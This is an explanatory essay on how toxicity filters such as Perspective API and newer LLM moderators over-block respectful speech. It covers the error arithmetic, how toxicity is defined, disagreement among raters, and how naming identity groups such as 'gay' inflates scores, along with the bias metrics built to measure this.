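# Over-blocking by toxicity filters and the free-speech concern

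## How toxicity filters work and what over-blocking means

A toxicity filter is software that scores text for abuse and acts on the score. It may delete a comment, hide it, hold it for a human moderator or warn its author. News sites, forums and social networks use these filters because they receive more comments than their staff can read. Developers of AI chatbots also use them to remove abusive text from training data and to test what their models write.

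Toxicity filters make two kinds of mistakes. Under-blocking means leaving up speech that breaks the site's rules. Over-blocking means hiding, removing or refusing speech that breaks no rule the filter is meant to enforce. Critics worry most about over-blocking respectful talk about race, religion, sexuality or politics, because public debate on those subjects depends on people being able to speak plainly about them.

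The usual definition of toxicity comes from Google's Perspective API. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a page by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them matters a good deal, but this one is enough to explain how a filter handles a comment.

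### One comment, from text to action

Nieman Lab, a publication about the news industry, listed several comments that Perspective rated high in toxicity when it launched. In one, the writer said that climate change is real and added, "If you think differently you're an idiot."

The publisher's software sends the comment to a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that one such classifier, Perspective, receives only the text, without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what it replies to, and scores only the first 501 characters.

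The filter returns a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely readers are to find the comment toxic, not how bad the comment is. Perspective's own explanation, which a user quoted in a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, is that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. On that reading, a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a cruel remark in polite words. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading and argue that the score corresponds neither to severity nor to the share of people who would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a mix that real comment sections do not have.

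The site then compares the score with a threshold set by its owner, and the filter acts if the score is higher. The default is 0.8 in the comment software of The Coral Project, which makes open-source tools for newsrooms. A reply on GitHub to a question about another classifier suggested starting at 0.7, depending on which kind of error the user can better tolerate. Among the launch samples, Perspective gave middling scores to both "Fools" and "You either trust in God or think you are smarter than him," so a threshold low enough to stop the first comment may well stop the second.

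Last comes the action, and here sites differ widely:

- The Coral Project's plugin for Perspective warns the author and rejects comments above the threshold. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the software skips the check.
- Discourse, a forum program, let administrators set thresholds for warning authors before they posted and for flagging posts to moderators.
- The New York Times used scores to arrange the queue of its human moderators, who saw first the comments most likely to win approval. CNN (2017) reported that the paper hoped eventually to publish some comments with no human review at all.
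- Readers can do the filtering themselves. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes Tune, an experimental browser extension with which people set how much toxicity they want to see.

The effect of a high score on a harmless comment therefore depends on what the software does with it. If the software only warns, the author loses a few seconds or perhaps gives up on posting. If it sends the comment to a queue, the comment stays hidden until somebody approves it, which in a fast discussion may be too late to matter. If it rejects the comment automatically, the comment never appears. A warning alone is not over-blocking, but it can contribute to a chilling effect, in which people withhold permitted speech because they fear a penalty or removal.

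Whether a deletion counts as over-blocking also depends on the site's own rules. A forum that bans all swearing does not over-block when it deletes a swear word used in a friendly way. Some users may think the rule is silly, but a more accurate filter would not resolve that complaint, because it would only enforce the rule more thoroughly.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

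The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2026) count keyword blacklists among the automated tools that commercial platforms have used for many years. The software blocks any text that contains a listed word and allows the rest, without giving a graded score. This method is cheap, and anyone can see why it blocked a comment. However, it also blocks complaints that quote a listed slur, and it misses insults made up of ordinary words.

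A trained classifier such as Perspective learns from a large set of comments that people have labelled. The program adjusts its internal settings until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. One of Jigsaw's public datasets holds 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each judged by ten people on whether it was a personal attack. Another holds about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The program is never given the rule the labellers applied. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

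The classifier learns from how annotators actually labelled comments, which can differ from the stated definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found such a gap in Perspective. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. To change the rule, a developer has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. However, the classifier is fast (Perspective answers in about a tenth of a second) and cheap to run on every comment, which is why news sites and forums adopted it.

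A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text system behind chatbots, can apply a written rule directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The model receives an instruction, the written policy and the post. The paper's sample prompt also has room for the account's name, self-description, country, follower count and recent posts, which Perspective never had. The model produces a passage of reasoning, a verdict and a probability that the post breaks the policy. A threshold then turns the probability into a decision, as before. Because the policy is part of the input, a site can revise the rule by editing a paragraph.

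OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading LLM, and that the LLM needs too much time and computing power to scale easily to everything on a platform. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and gives the LLM only what they flag. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in how a policy is phrased or presented can also alter decisions about the same content. Some designs add worked examples to make the model more consistent. One prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes ten labelled precedents for every type of violation and ten safe posts.

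Thresholds also work differently with LLMs. Liu and colleagues observed that a model that reasons before answering tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, because it has usually reached a decision by the time it produces a number. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore has little effect. To fix this, they have the model reason through the same post several times, then average the results.

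Meta is now moving to this method. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company would make the transition over the next few years, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said it had begun deploying the more advanced systems. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on the outside firms whose staff review posts by hand.

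### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a site runs 100 comments through a filter, and 10 of them are actually abusive. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable comments | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The 9 acceptable comments that the filter flags are false positives, and the 2 abusive comments that it passes are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the filter flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 8 out of 17, or 47 percent. The base rate is the share of all comments that are abusive, here 10 percent.

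People often confuse a filter's false positive rate, the share of acceptable comments it flags, with the share of its flags that are wrong. The two can differ widely. A filter might flag 80 percent of abusive comments and 10 percent of acceptable ones. On a site where 1 comment in 100 is abusive, it would flag 8 of the 10 abusive comments in every 1,000 and 99 of the 990 acceptable ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 7 percent, so more than nine flags in ten would be mistakes. On a collection in which half the comments are abusive, the same filter's precision would be 89 percent.

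Perspective's scores raise the same difficulty. Jigsaw normalised them against an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, so a score of 0.8, taken at face value, means odds of four to one that a comment is toxic in such a collection. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, the same score means odds of four to nine, or a probability of about 31 percent.

Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer acceptable comments but miss more abusive ones. At a higher threshold, the filter in the table might flag only 2 acceptable comments, but it might also catch only 5 abusive ones instead of 8. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate acceptable comments from abusive ones.

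An overall false positive rate can also hide errors concentrated in particular subjects. If 10 of the 90 acceptable comments discuss religion or sexuality, and 5 of the 9 false positives are among them, the false positive rate is 50 percent for those 10 comments and 5 percent for the other 80. A site that looked only at the overall rate of 10 percent would miss this difference. Company reports tend to give even less information. Meta publishes the precision of its removals, which was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Readers cannot calculate from precision alone what share of acceptable posts on a given subject the company removes.

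### Perspective's rise and closure

Researchers learned much of what they know about over-blocking from Perspective, which Jigsaw launched on 23 February 2017 as an API, a service that other programs can call over the internet. The New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia had tried it first, and Fortune (2017) reported that anyone could request access from that day. Some people were already criticising such efforts as censorship, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in its report on the release, *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?*

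The first publishers to use toxicity filters hoped the filters might let them host more speech. The New York Times had 14 moderators reading about 12,000 comments a day, according to CNN, and could open comments on only a tenth of its articles. In June 2017 it raised that to about a quarter, using a tool it developed with Jigsaw. A year later, a post on Google's company blog titled *New York Times* (Adams, 2018) reported that the paper had tripled the number of articles open to comment. El País had considered closing its comments altogether before it turned to Perspective, according to Google's *How El País used AI to make their comments section less toxic*.

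Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The service came to cover 18 languages, and Jigsaw never charged for it. Hartmann and colleagues think it spread largely because it was free, fast and carried the Google name, and otherwise out of habit. Once enough studies had used Perspective, researchers had to keep using it for their results to be comparable.

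Researchers found 241 papers that use or examine Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detection systems, 50 to measure how people talk online, 29 to filter the text on which AI models train, and 61 to grade what the models write. The other 18 were critiques. AI companies used Perspective in similar ways. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used a test in which a model completes half-sentences designed to elicit toxic text and Perspective scores the results.

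Relying so heavily on Perspective caused two problems. First, Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so a score from one year may not match a score from the next. Hartmann and colleagues cite a re-run of the half-sentence test in which a later version of Perspective reclassified around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Second, when a developer uses Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the finished model, the developer cannot tell from the grade what the filter wrongly removed.

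Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI has evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another system. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it.

The influence of Jigsaw's Perspective will outlast the tool. Detoxify, reportedly the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions and so reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. The long record of Perspective's faults is not proof that it was worse than its rivals, because Jigsaw published its data and its own bias tests, and no comparable evidence exists for closed competitors.

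### The argument in five premises

The complaint about over-blocking is really several claims, and people who dispute it are often disputing different ones. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Filters score features of text that tend to go with abuse, and not abuse itself.
2. Respectful talk on contested subjects shares many of those features. (A contested subject is one on which reasonable people disagree strongly, and which often concerns social groups or politics.)
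3. False positives therefore gather in talk on those subjects.
4. At the scale on which sites use filters, this removes or deters a great deal of valuable speech.
5. That loss is a harm to free speech, to be weighed against the good the filter does.

Premise 1 is based on the trained classifier described above. A classifier trained only to match labels will use anything in the text that helps predict them, whether or not that is what made the comment abusive. How far the premise holds for an LLM that works from a written policy is a separate question, and it is pressing because platforms are switching to these LLMs.

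Vasserman gave an example of premise 2 from Jigsaw. She explained that people online harass certain groups so often that the names of those groups appear frequently in toxic text, and a model may learn to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word. Jigsaw responded by adding training examples that used such words harmlessly. Premise 3 is a claim about rates, so one can test it by comparing the false positive rate on contested subjects with the rate elsewhere, as in the invented case of 50 percent versus 5 percent.

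Premise 4 depends on how sites use the scores as much as on the scores themselves. At 500 million requests a day, a false positive on one request in a thousand would mean half a million false positives a day. But some of those requests came from researchers, and others fed review queues, where a person could still approve the comment. The premise also assumes that the lost speech was worth something to the discussion, which can't be established from an error rate.

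Premise 5 is a moral and legal claim. In a 2025 declaration that York and McSherry quote, free-expression officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship." York and McSherry share the concern and call such failures a predictable result of automating complex judgments about language and culture. They also grant that automation benefits human moderators by sparing them some of the worst material. Someone could accept every technical claim on the list and still hold that a private website doesn't violate anyone's freedom of speech when it deletes a polite comment by mistake, or that the abuse a filter keeps out would have silenced more people than the filter does.

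## Toxic, uncivil, hateful, illegal and constructive speech

The argument's first premise is that filters score features that tend to accompany abuse, rather than abuse itself. Testing this premise requires some idea of what abuse is, but people who argue about filters use several words for it as if they meant the same thing. At least five properties need to be distinguished.

| Property | What gives a comment this property | What decides it |
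|---|---|---|
| Toxic | It is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave | Readers' reactions |
| Uncivil | It has a harsh tone, with swearing, name-calling or shouting in capitals | The wording |
| Intolerant | It attacks people's rights or equal standing, often because of their group; hate speech is one form | The meaning |
| Illegal | It breaks a law, for example against threats | The law of the country |
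| Constructive | It adds reasons, evidence, experience or a real question | The contribution to the discussion |

A comment can have one of these properties without the others. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" is profane but attacks nobody, and everyone who rated it for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) found it not at all toxic. Perspective still gave it a toxicity score of 0.83.

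Other comments are both toxic and constructive. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a reader of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. The reader called Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Hillary Clinton "craven", then argued that the next woman to run should outshine the man instead of sinking to his level.

A calm comment can deny other people equal rights. In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) studied political talk on Usenet, an early network of internet forums. One poster there called gay sex unnatural and asked of gay people, "how can they even think they are equal". Another posted a long manifesto for white supremacy that contained no rude words. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech of that kind unless it threatens someone or incites imminent violence, so the manifesto was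 probably lawful as well as hateful, though a German court might rule differently. Illegal text can also be polite, such as a friendly offer of stolen credit card numbers.

### Tone and substance

Papacharissi argued that good manners and respect for democracy are separate, and that scholars who confuse them overlook the value of heated debate. She used "impolite" for bad manners and kept "uncivil" for messages that threaten democracy or other people's rights, or that stereotype a social group. Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, draws nearly the same line with different labels, defining incivility by a comment's tone and intolerance by its substance. Under her test, a comment is only uncivil if removing the swear word or insult would make it civil without changing its substance. A comment that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote is intolerant even though it contains no swear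 word or insult.

In Rossini's terms, 15 percent of the 268 Usenet messages in Papacharissi's sample were only uncivil, 8 percent were intolerant but polite, and 7 percent were both. So about half of the intolerant messages were polite. Papacharissi's category for these intolerant messages was broad. Even "liberal" could count as a stereotype if the writer used it as a label for an opponent, and only 11 messages threatened anyone's rights. She found that people who had been rude in the heat of the moment often apologised, while those who had attacked groups or rights never did.

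Rossini's larger study found a similar pattern. Two independent coders reliably classified 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news stories from 2015, some posted on Facebook and some on the news sites themselves. About 38 percent of the comments were uncivil, and 8 percent were intolerant, meaning that they attacked someone's equal standing. Of the intolerant comments, 48 percent were civil in tone, while only 11 percent of the uncivil comments were intolerant. A filter that detected incivility perfectly would therefore miss nearly half of the intolerant comments, and almost nine in ten of the comments it flagged would not be intolerant.

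The rude comments also tended to appear where people were arguing. The odds of incivility were about 1.3 times as high when commenters disagreed, and incivility was more common in comments that gave reasons for an opinion. Length may partly explain the link with giving reasons, because a longer comment has more room for both a reason and an insult, and Rossini lists topic and platform as controls in that comparison, but not length. She also counted any attempt at a reason, however bad. Intolerant comments were less likely to include reasons and more likely to appear under stories about minorities.

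Toxicity filters respond to more than tone, but their worst mistakes resemble those of a filter that judges tone alone. Kumar and colleagues selected the 200 comments on which the Perspective classifier and human raters differed most. Among the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82 percent contained profanity that the raters did not mind. Among the 100 that it scored too low, 39 percent were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. These extreme cases do not give overall error rates, but they suggest that the classifier relied on swear words and negative words that often accompany abuse.

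Software has more trouble detecting intolerant substance than impolite style. For *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, crowd workers labeled 13,000 American political tweets separately for each. The paper found that detecting incivility often required an understanding of meaning and social context that challenged the best classifiers tested.

A tone filter is a poor way to find hate, but rudeness can still do harm, and a site can have good reasons to want less of it. Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Crisis of Civility?*, found that political conversations that start out uncivil tend to become more so, although a heated subject could produce both the rude opening and the rude replies. Rossini studied messages, not their effects on readers. Rossini and Vaccari (2025), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, describe an experiment in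 four countries that varies tone and type of intolerance separately, which should help to measure those effects.

### Whether toxic comments contribute less

Filters that block toxic comments can also block constructive ones, because some comments are both. In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) studied 1,121 comments on ten Globe and Mail articles. Crowd workers read each article and judged whether the comments were constructive, meaning roughly that they were relevant, made specific points and backed them with evidence. The workers also rated toxicity, and found 18 percent of the constructive comments toxic to some degree, compared with 21 percent of the rest. Kolhatkar and Taboada concluded that constructiveness and toxicity are "orthogonal", or independent.

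That conclusion is too strong for the more toxic comments. Most of the toxic comments counted were only "mildly toxic", a level that included anger and frustration. The two higher levels contained 11 of the 603 constructive comments (1.8 percent) and 31 of the 518 others (6.0 percent), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Seriously toxic comments were less likely to be constructive, though about a quarter of them still were.

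The later study by Kolhatkar and colleagues covered 12,000 comments from the same newspaper and used toxicity scores from Perspective. The correlation between toxicity and constructiveness was −0.02, which means there was almost no linear relation between them. Lack of substance counted about three times as heavily as provocation or disrespect in raters' judgments that a comment was unconstructive.

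Raters' judgments of whether a comment was constructive depended to some extent on whether they agreed with it. But when Kolhatkar and colleagues paired a rater who shared a comment's view with one who rejected it, the two agreed on whether it was constructive 81 percent of the time. Overall agreement among raters was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for an earlier dataset on toxicity.

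A larger problem with the sample is that The Globe and Mail had already removed the worst comments, so very toxic ones were rare. The near-zero correlation therefore applies only to the comments left after moderation. Among those, a newspaper that lowered its toxicity threshold would lose constructive comments about as readily as empty ones.

The result also depends on the definition. *Classifying Constructive Comments* let a disrespectful comment count as constructive if it had enough other strengths. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) describes Jigsaw's experimental "constructive" score as a tool for ranking comments. That score requires points made "without disrespect or provocation", so the comment about Trump and Clinton can't qualify, whatever its argument. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive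 Comments Online* (2024) adds that most of the known features of constructive comments, including a tendency to disagree openly, come from research on Western news sites. Readers elsewhere may value different features.

### Who finds a comment toxic

Kumar and colleagues measured how much people agree on what is toxic. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment received five ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

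Only 15 percent of the comments got the same rating from all five raters, a strict test on a five-step scale. Raters would probably agree more often on ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately chose many comments for the study with mid-range Perspective scores, where a pilot survey had found the most disagreement.

With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. LGBTQ+ people and devout people are often on opposite sides of online arguments, but both groups were more likely to call a comment toxic. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others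 targeted. There were no significant differences between men and women or between liberals and conservatives.

Kumar and colleagues then tried giving each person a separate threshold for Perspective's scores, based on which comments that person wanted to see. The filter matched people's wishes 37 percent of the time with one threshold for everybody, and an average of 68 percent of the time with personal thresholds. The 86 percent improvement reported in the paper is the relative gain between these two figures.

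Even so, the comparison makes personal tuning look better than it is. The researchers chose the shared threshold to balance catching unwanted comments against wrongly flagging wanted ones. The resulting threshold was very low, and only 35 percent of the comments it flagged were unwanted. The unwanted share of the whole sample was almost certainly no higher, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65 percent of the time, nearly as often as the personal thresholds. The researchers also don't describe testing each person's threshold on a separate set of comments, and a threshold fitted to someone's answers will look more accurate on those answers than on new ones. Thresholds for whole groups, such as an age band, improved accuracy by at most 21 percent, so much of the disagreement seems to be between people in the same group.

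Human moderators regularly disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 subreddits, the forums within Reddit. Most were political or controversial forums that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. In about one case in seven, two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. The true rate may well be higher, since a decision that nobody else reviewed counts as undisputed.

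Alipour and colleagues counted bots as moderators, so many of these disputes were not disagreements between people. In 87 percent of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore what the bot had removed. One bot removed a remark by someone who jokingly called himself a "europoor", a word on its racism list. The exact share of disputes involving bots is uncertain, because they also report that 54 percent of disputed cases involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with the 87 percent.

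Disputes between human moderators seem harder for LLMs to judge than cases where humans overruled a bot. The researchers gave several LLMs each forum's rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. On a measure where random guessing would score about 0.5, the best model scored 0.59 when humans had overruled a bot and 0.51 when humans had disagreed with each other. The logs end in November 2022 and newer models might do better, but when moderators disagree, there is no agreed answer for a model to match.

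The word "toxic" can make judgments about speech sound more objective than they are. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises an analysis by Anna Gibson, Niall Docherty and Tarleton Gillespie of interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators had no consistent definition of "toxic". Some applied it to a single exchange, others to a person or a whole group, and one knew the word only from talk about romantic relationships. Gibson and her co-authors argue that the term gives moderators a respectable way to present personal judgments about what is good for the group.

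### When a rough standard is enough

A site arguably needs only a toxicity rule that most of its users can live with, since referees and newspaper editors also work with standards that nobody can define exactly. The evidence partly supports this. In the pilot survey by Kumar and colleagues, raters agreed with each other 90 percent of the time about comments that Perspective scored below 0.1 and 80 percent of the time about those above 0.9, but only 65 percent of the time about those between 0.5 and 0.6. High scores were less reliable in the main survey, where only about half of the comments above 0.9 had a typical rating of moderately toxic or worse.

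A rough standard for toxicity works best when the score informs a broad comparison or helps a person decide what to read first. For example, *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher, a cut-off that two people checked on 200 comments. The researchers then trained a second classifier to separate targeted from untargeted toxicity. It was noticeably less reliable than the human coders, so they warn that small differences between groups or periods may be classifier error. A large difference across 30,000 comments can still be real even if many of them are misclassified.

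The argument that a filter is right on average is weaker when software removes individual comments automatically, because that average doesn't help a commenter whose post disappears. It is weaker still when disagreement about what is toxic follows group lines, because one threshold will then suit some groups better than others. Concrete rules help reduce disagreement. Reddit moderators seldom disagreed about formatting or links, but they did so more often about trolling, where they had to guess what the writer intended.

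Replacing the classifier with an LLM does not by itself improve the rule for what counts as toxic. The labelling prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses Perspective's old wording, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", so a developer who adopts that prompt is still applying the same standard.

### What counts as a false positive

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the rule being applied, and Rossini's figures show how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a site runs 1,000 comments, in the proportions she found, through a filter that flags every uncivil comment and nothing else. The filter flags the same comments in every row below.

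| The site forbids | Correct flags | False positives | Missed comments | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 378 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Intolerance | 41 | 337 | 37 | 37% | 11% |
| Both | 378 | 0 | 37 | 0% | 100% |

A company that sells this filter could call it perfect and a critic could say that 89 percent of its flags are wrong, and both could be truthful because they would be judging it by different rules.

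Filters sometimes remove comments that don't break the rule they are enforcing. Alipour and colleagues describe a bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics that removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on its blocklist.

Researchers usually count a toxicity filter's mistakes by comparing its decisions with labels from crowd workers or with a moderator's last action. Crowd workers may define toxicity differently from the site's owner, and the moderator's last action may itself be a mistake. A filter with a low published false positive rate can therefore have a high one on a site that defines toxicity more narrowly.

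## Why naming a social group raises a toxicity score

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences that named certain social groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that such classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Researchers use "identity term" for a word that names a social group. The effect of these terms on scores is the best-documented cause of over-blocking and a good test of the premise that filters score what tends to accompany abuse.

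### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Suppose a classifier's training data contains 100 comments with the word "gay", and 60 of them are toxic because people on that site use the word mostly to insult each other. A classifier that looked only at this word would give every comment containing it a score of 60 percent, including "I am a gay man". The score is correct in the sense that it matches the share of training comments with that word that were toxic. If 400 harmless comments containing the word were added to the training data, only 60 of the 500 would be toxic, and the same sentence would score 12 percent under the same definition of toxicity.

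Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that some identity terms were overrepresented in toxic comments in their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in the whole collection, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice, while "atheist" and "feminist" were no more common. In a separate sample of the same comments, 9.6 percent were toxic. If that share also held for the training data, about 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

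A score of 58 percent is below the common removal threshold of 80 percent, but real classifiers combine the evidence from all the words in a comment. The figures above imply that "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If the other words in a blunt but acceptable comment suggest a 25 percent chance of toxicity, the odds are 1 to 3. A classifier that treated each word as separate evidence would multiply those odds by 13 for the word "gay". The result would be odds of 13 to 3, or a probability of 81 percent, and the filter would remove the comment.

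The neural networks that Dixon and colleagues used can take context into account, so in principle they could learn that "I am a gay man" is harmless. But the training data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that treating the word as a sign of toxicity rarely caused errors during training, so training did little to correct it. Harmless uses were scarcest in short comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. Short, friendly statements about oneself were therefore among the most likely to score too high.

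### The template test and the first remedy

To measure the error, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" and filled them with many identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appeared in the same templates, a fair classifier should make mistakes at about the same rate for each term.

They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

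False positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

A total of zero would mean that the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences at the same rate whichever group they name. The same sum for false negatives shows whether it misses abuse of some groups more often than abuse of others.

Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add training data. For each of the words with the most skewed use, they added Wikipedia passages containing it until, at each text length, texts with the word were toxic as often as texts overall. This took 4,620 passages, equal to less than 4 percent of the original training data. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5 percent were. As a control, they also trained networks with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added instead.

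The false positive difference fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages but rose slightly to 77.7 with the random ones, so the improvement came from the particular words rather than from having more text. These totals are too large for a single network, because each of the 51 terms can add at most 1. They probably cover all ten networks that the researchers trained for each condition. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the remedy and about 10 points afterwards.

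The remedy barely reduced general accuracy. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.960 to 0.959. Rates of missed abuse also differed less between terms. But about 70 percent of the original unevenness in false positives remained, and the method helps only with words that someone has thought to list.

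Dixon and colleagues point out that the same bias can also favour comments containing the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest toxicity scores, harmless comments containing the word might be published sooner than others.

### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

Calculating a false positive rate requires choosing a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that compare the scores directly. Let h and t be the scores of a randomly chosen harmless comment and a randomly chosen toxic comment about a group, and let H and T be the corresponding scores for comments from the rest of the data.

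| Measure | Formula | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(h < t) | The classifier cannot tell harmless from toxic comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(h < T) | Harmless comments about the group score like toxic comments about other things, which leads to over-blocking |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(H < t) | Toxic comments about the group score like harmless comments about other things, which leads to under-blocking |

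P stands for probability. Each measure is 1 when the classifier orders every such pair correctly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance.

Another measure, the average equality gap, detects smaller shifts. For harmless comments it is P(h > H) − ½, and for toxic comments it is P(t > T) − ½. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means comments about the group score neither higher nor lower than comparable comments about other things.

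Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On template sentences, the first version's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The figure was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". In the sixth version, it rose to 0.91 for "homosexual", 0.84 for "gay" and 0.98 for "lesbian".

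Subgroup AUC for "gay" was already 0.98 in the first version, so the model separated harmless sentences from toxic ones very well when they all contained the word. The word had raised all their scores together. Much of that rise remained in the sixth version. The average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" only moved from 0.48 to 0.47, so they still outscored other harmless sentences about 97 percent of the time, although they no longer outscored most of the toxic ones.

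A word's frequency in toxic comments does not explain every case. In Dixon's collection of Wikipedia comments, "bisexual" was rarer in the toxic comments than in the collection as a whole, yet the first version of Perspective gave harmless sentences higher toxicity scores when they contained the word. One possible reason is that neural networks treat words as similar when they appear in similar contexts, so "bisexual" may have picked up part of the association between "gay" and toxicity.

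Template sentences are much simpler than the comments people write in arguments. Borkan and colleagues therefore collected 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels and had people mark which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, mostly in the same direction. Harmless comments about black, gay and Jewish people were among those whose toxicity scores the models inflated most. The newer model did better on short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most examples, but improved much less when comments of all lengths were included. Results for black and Asian people did not improve even on short comments, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

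### Whether the association is real

A defender of the filters could reply that the classifier has learned a real correlation. In the data from Borkan and colleagues, 28 percent of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. A comment that mentions gay people is therefore more likely than average to be toxic, and using that fact should make the classifier's guesses more accurate.

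This would be a good reply if the word were the only information the classifier had, but it also has the rest of the comment. A reader can see that "I am a gay man" is harmless without statistics about other people's comments. The 72 percent of comments that were not toxic also have different authors from the rest, so a penalty on the word penalizes people for what strangers wrote.

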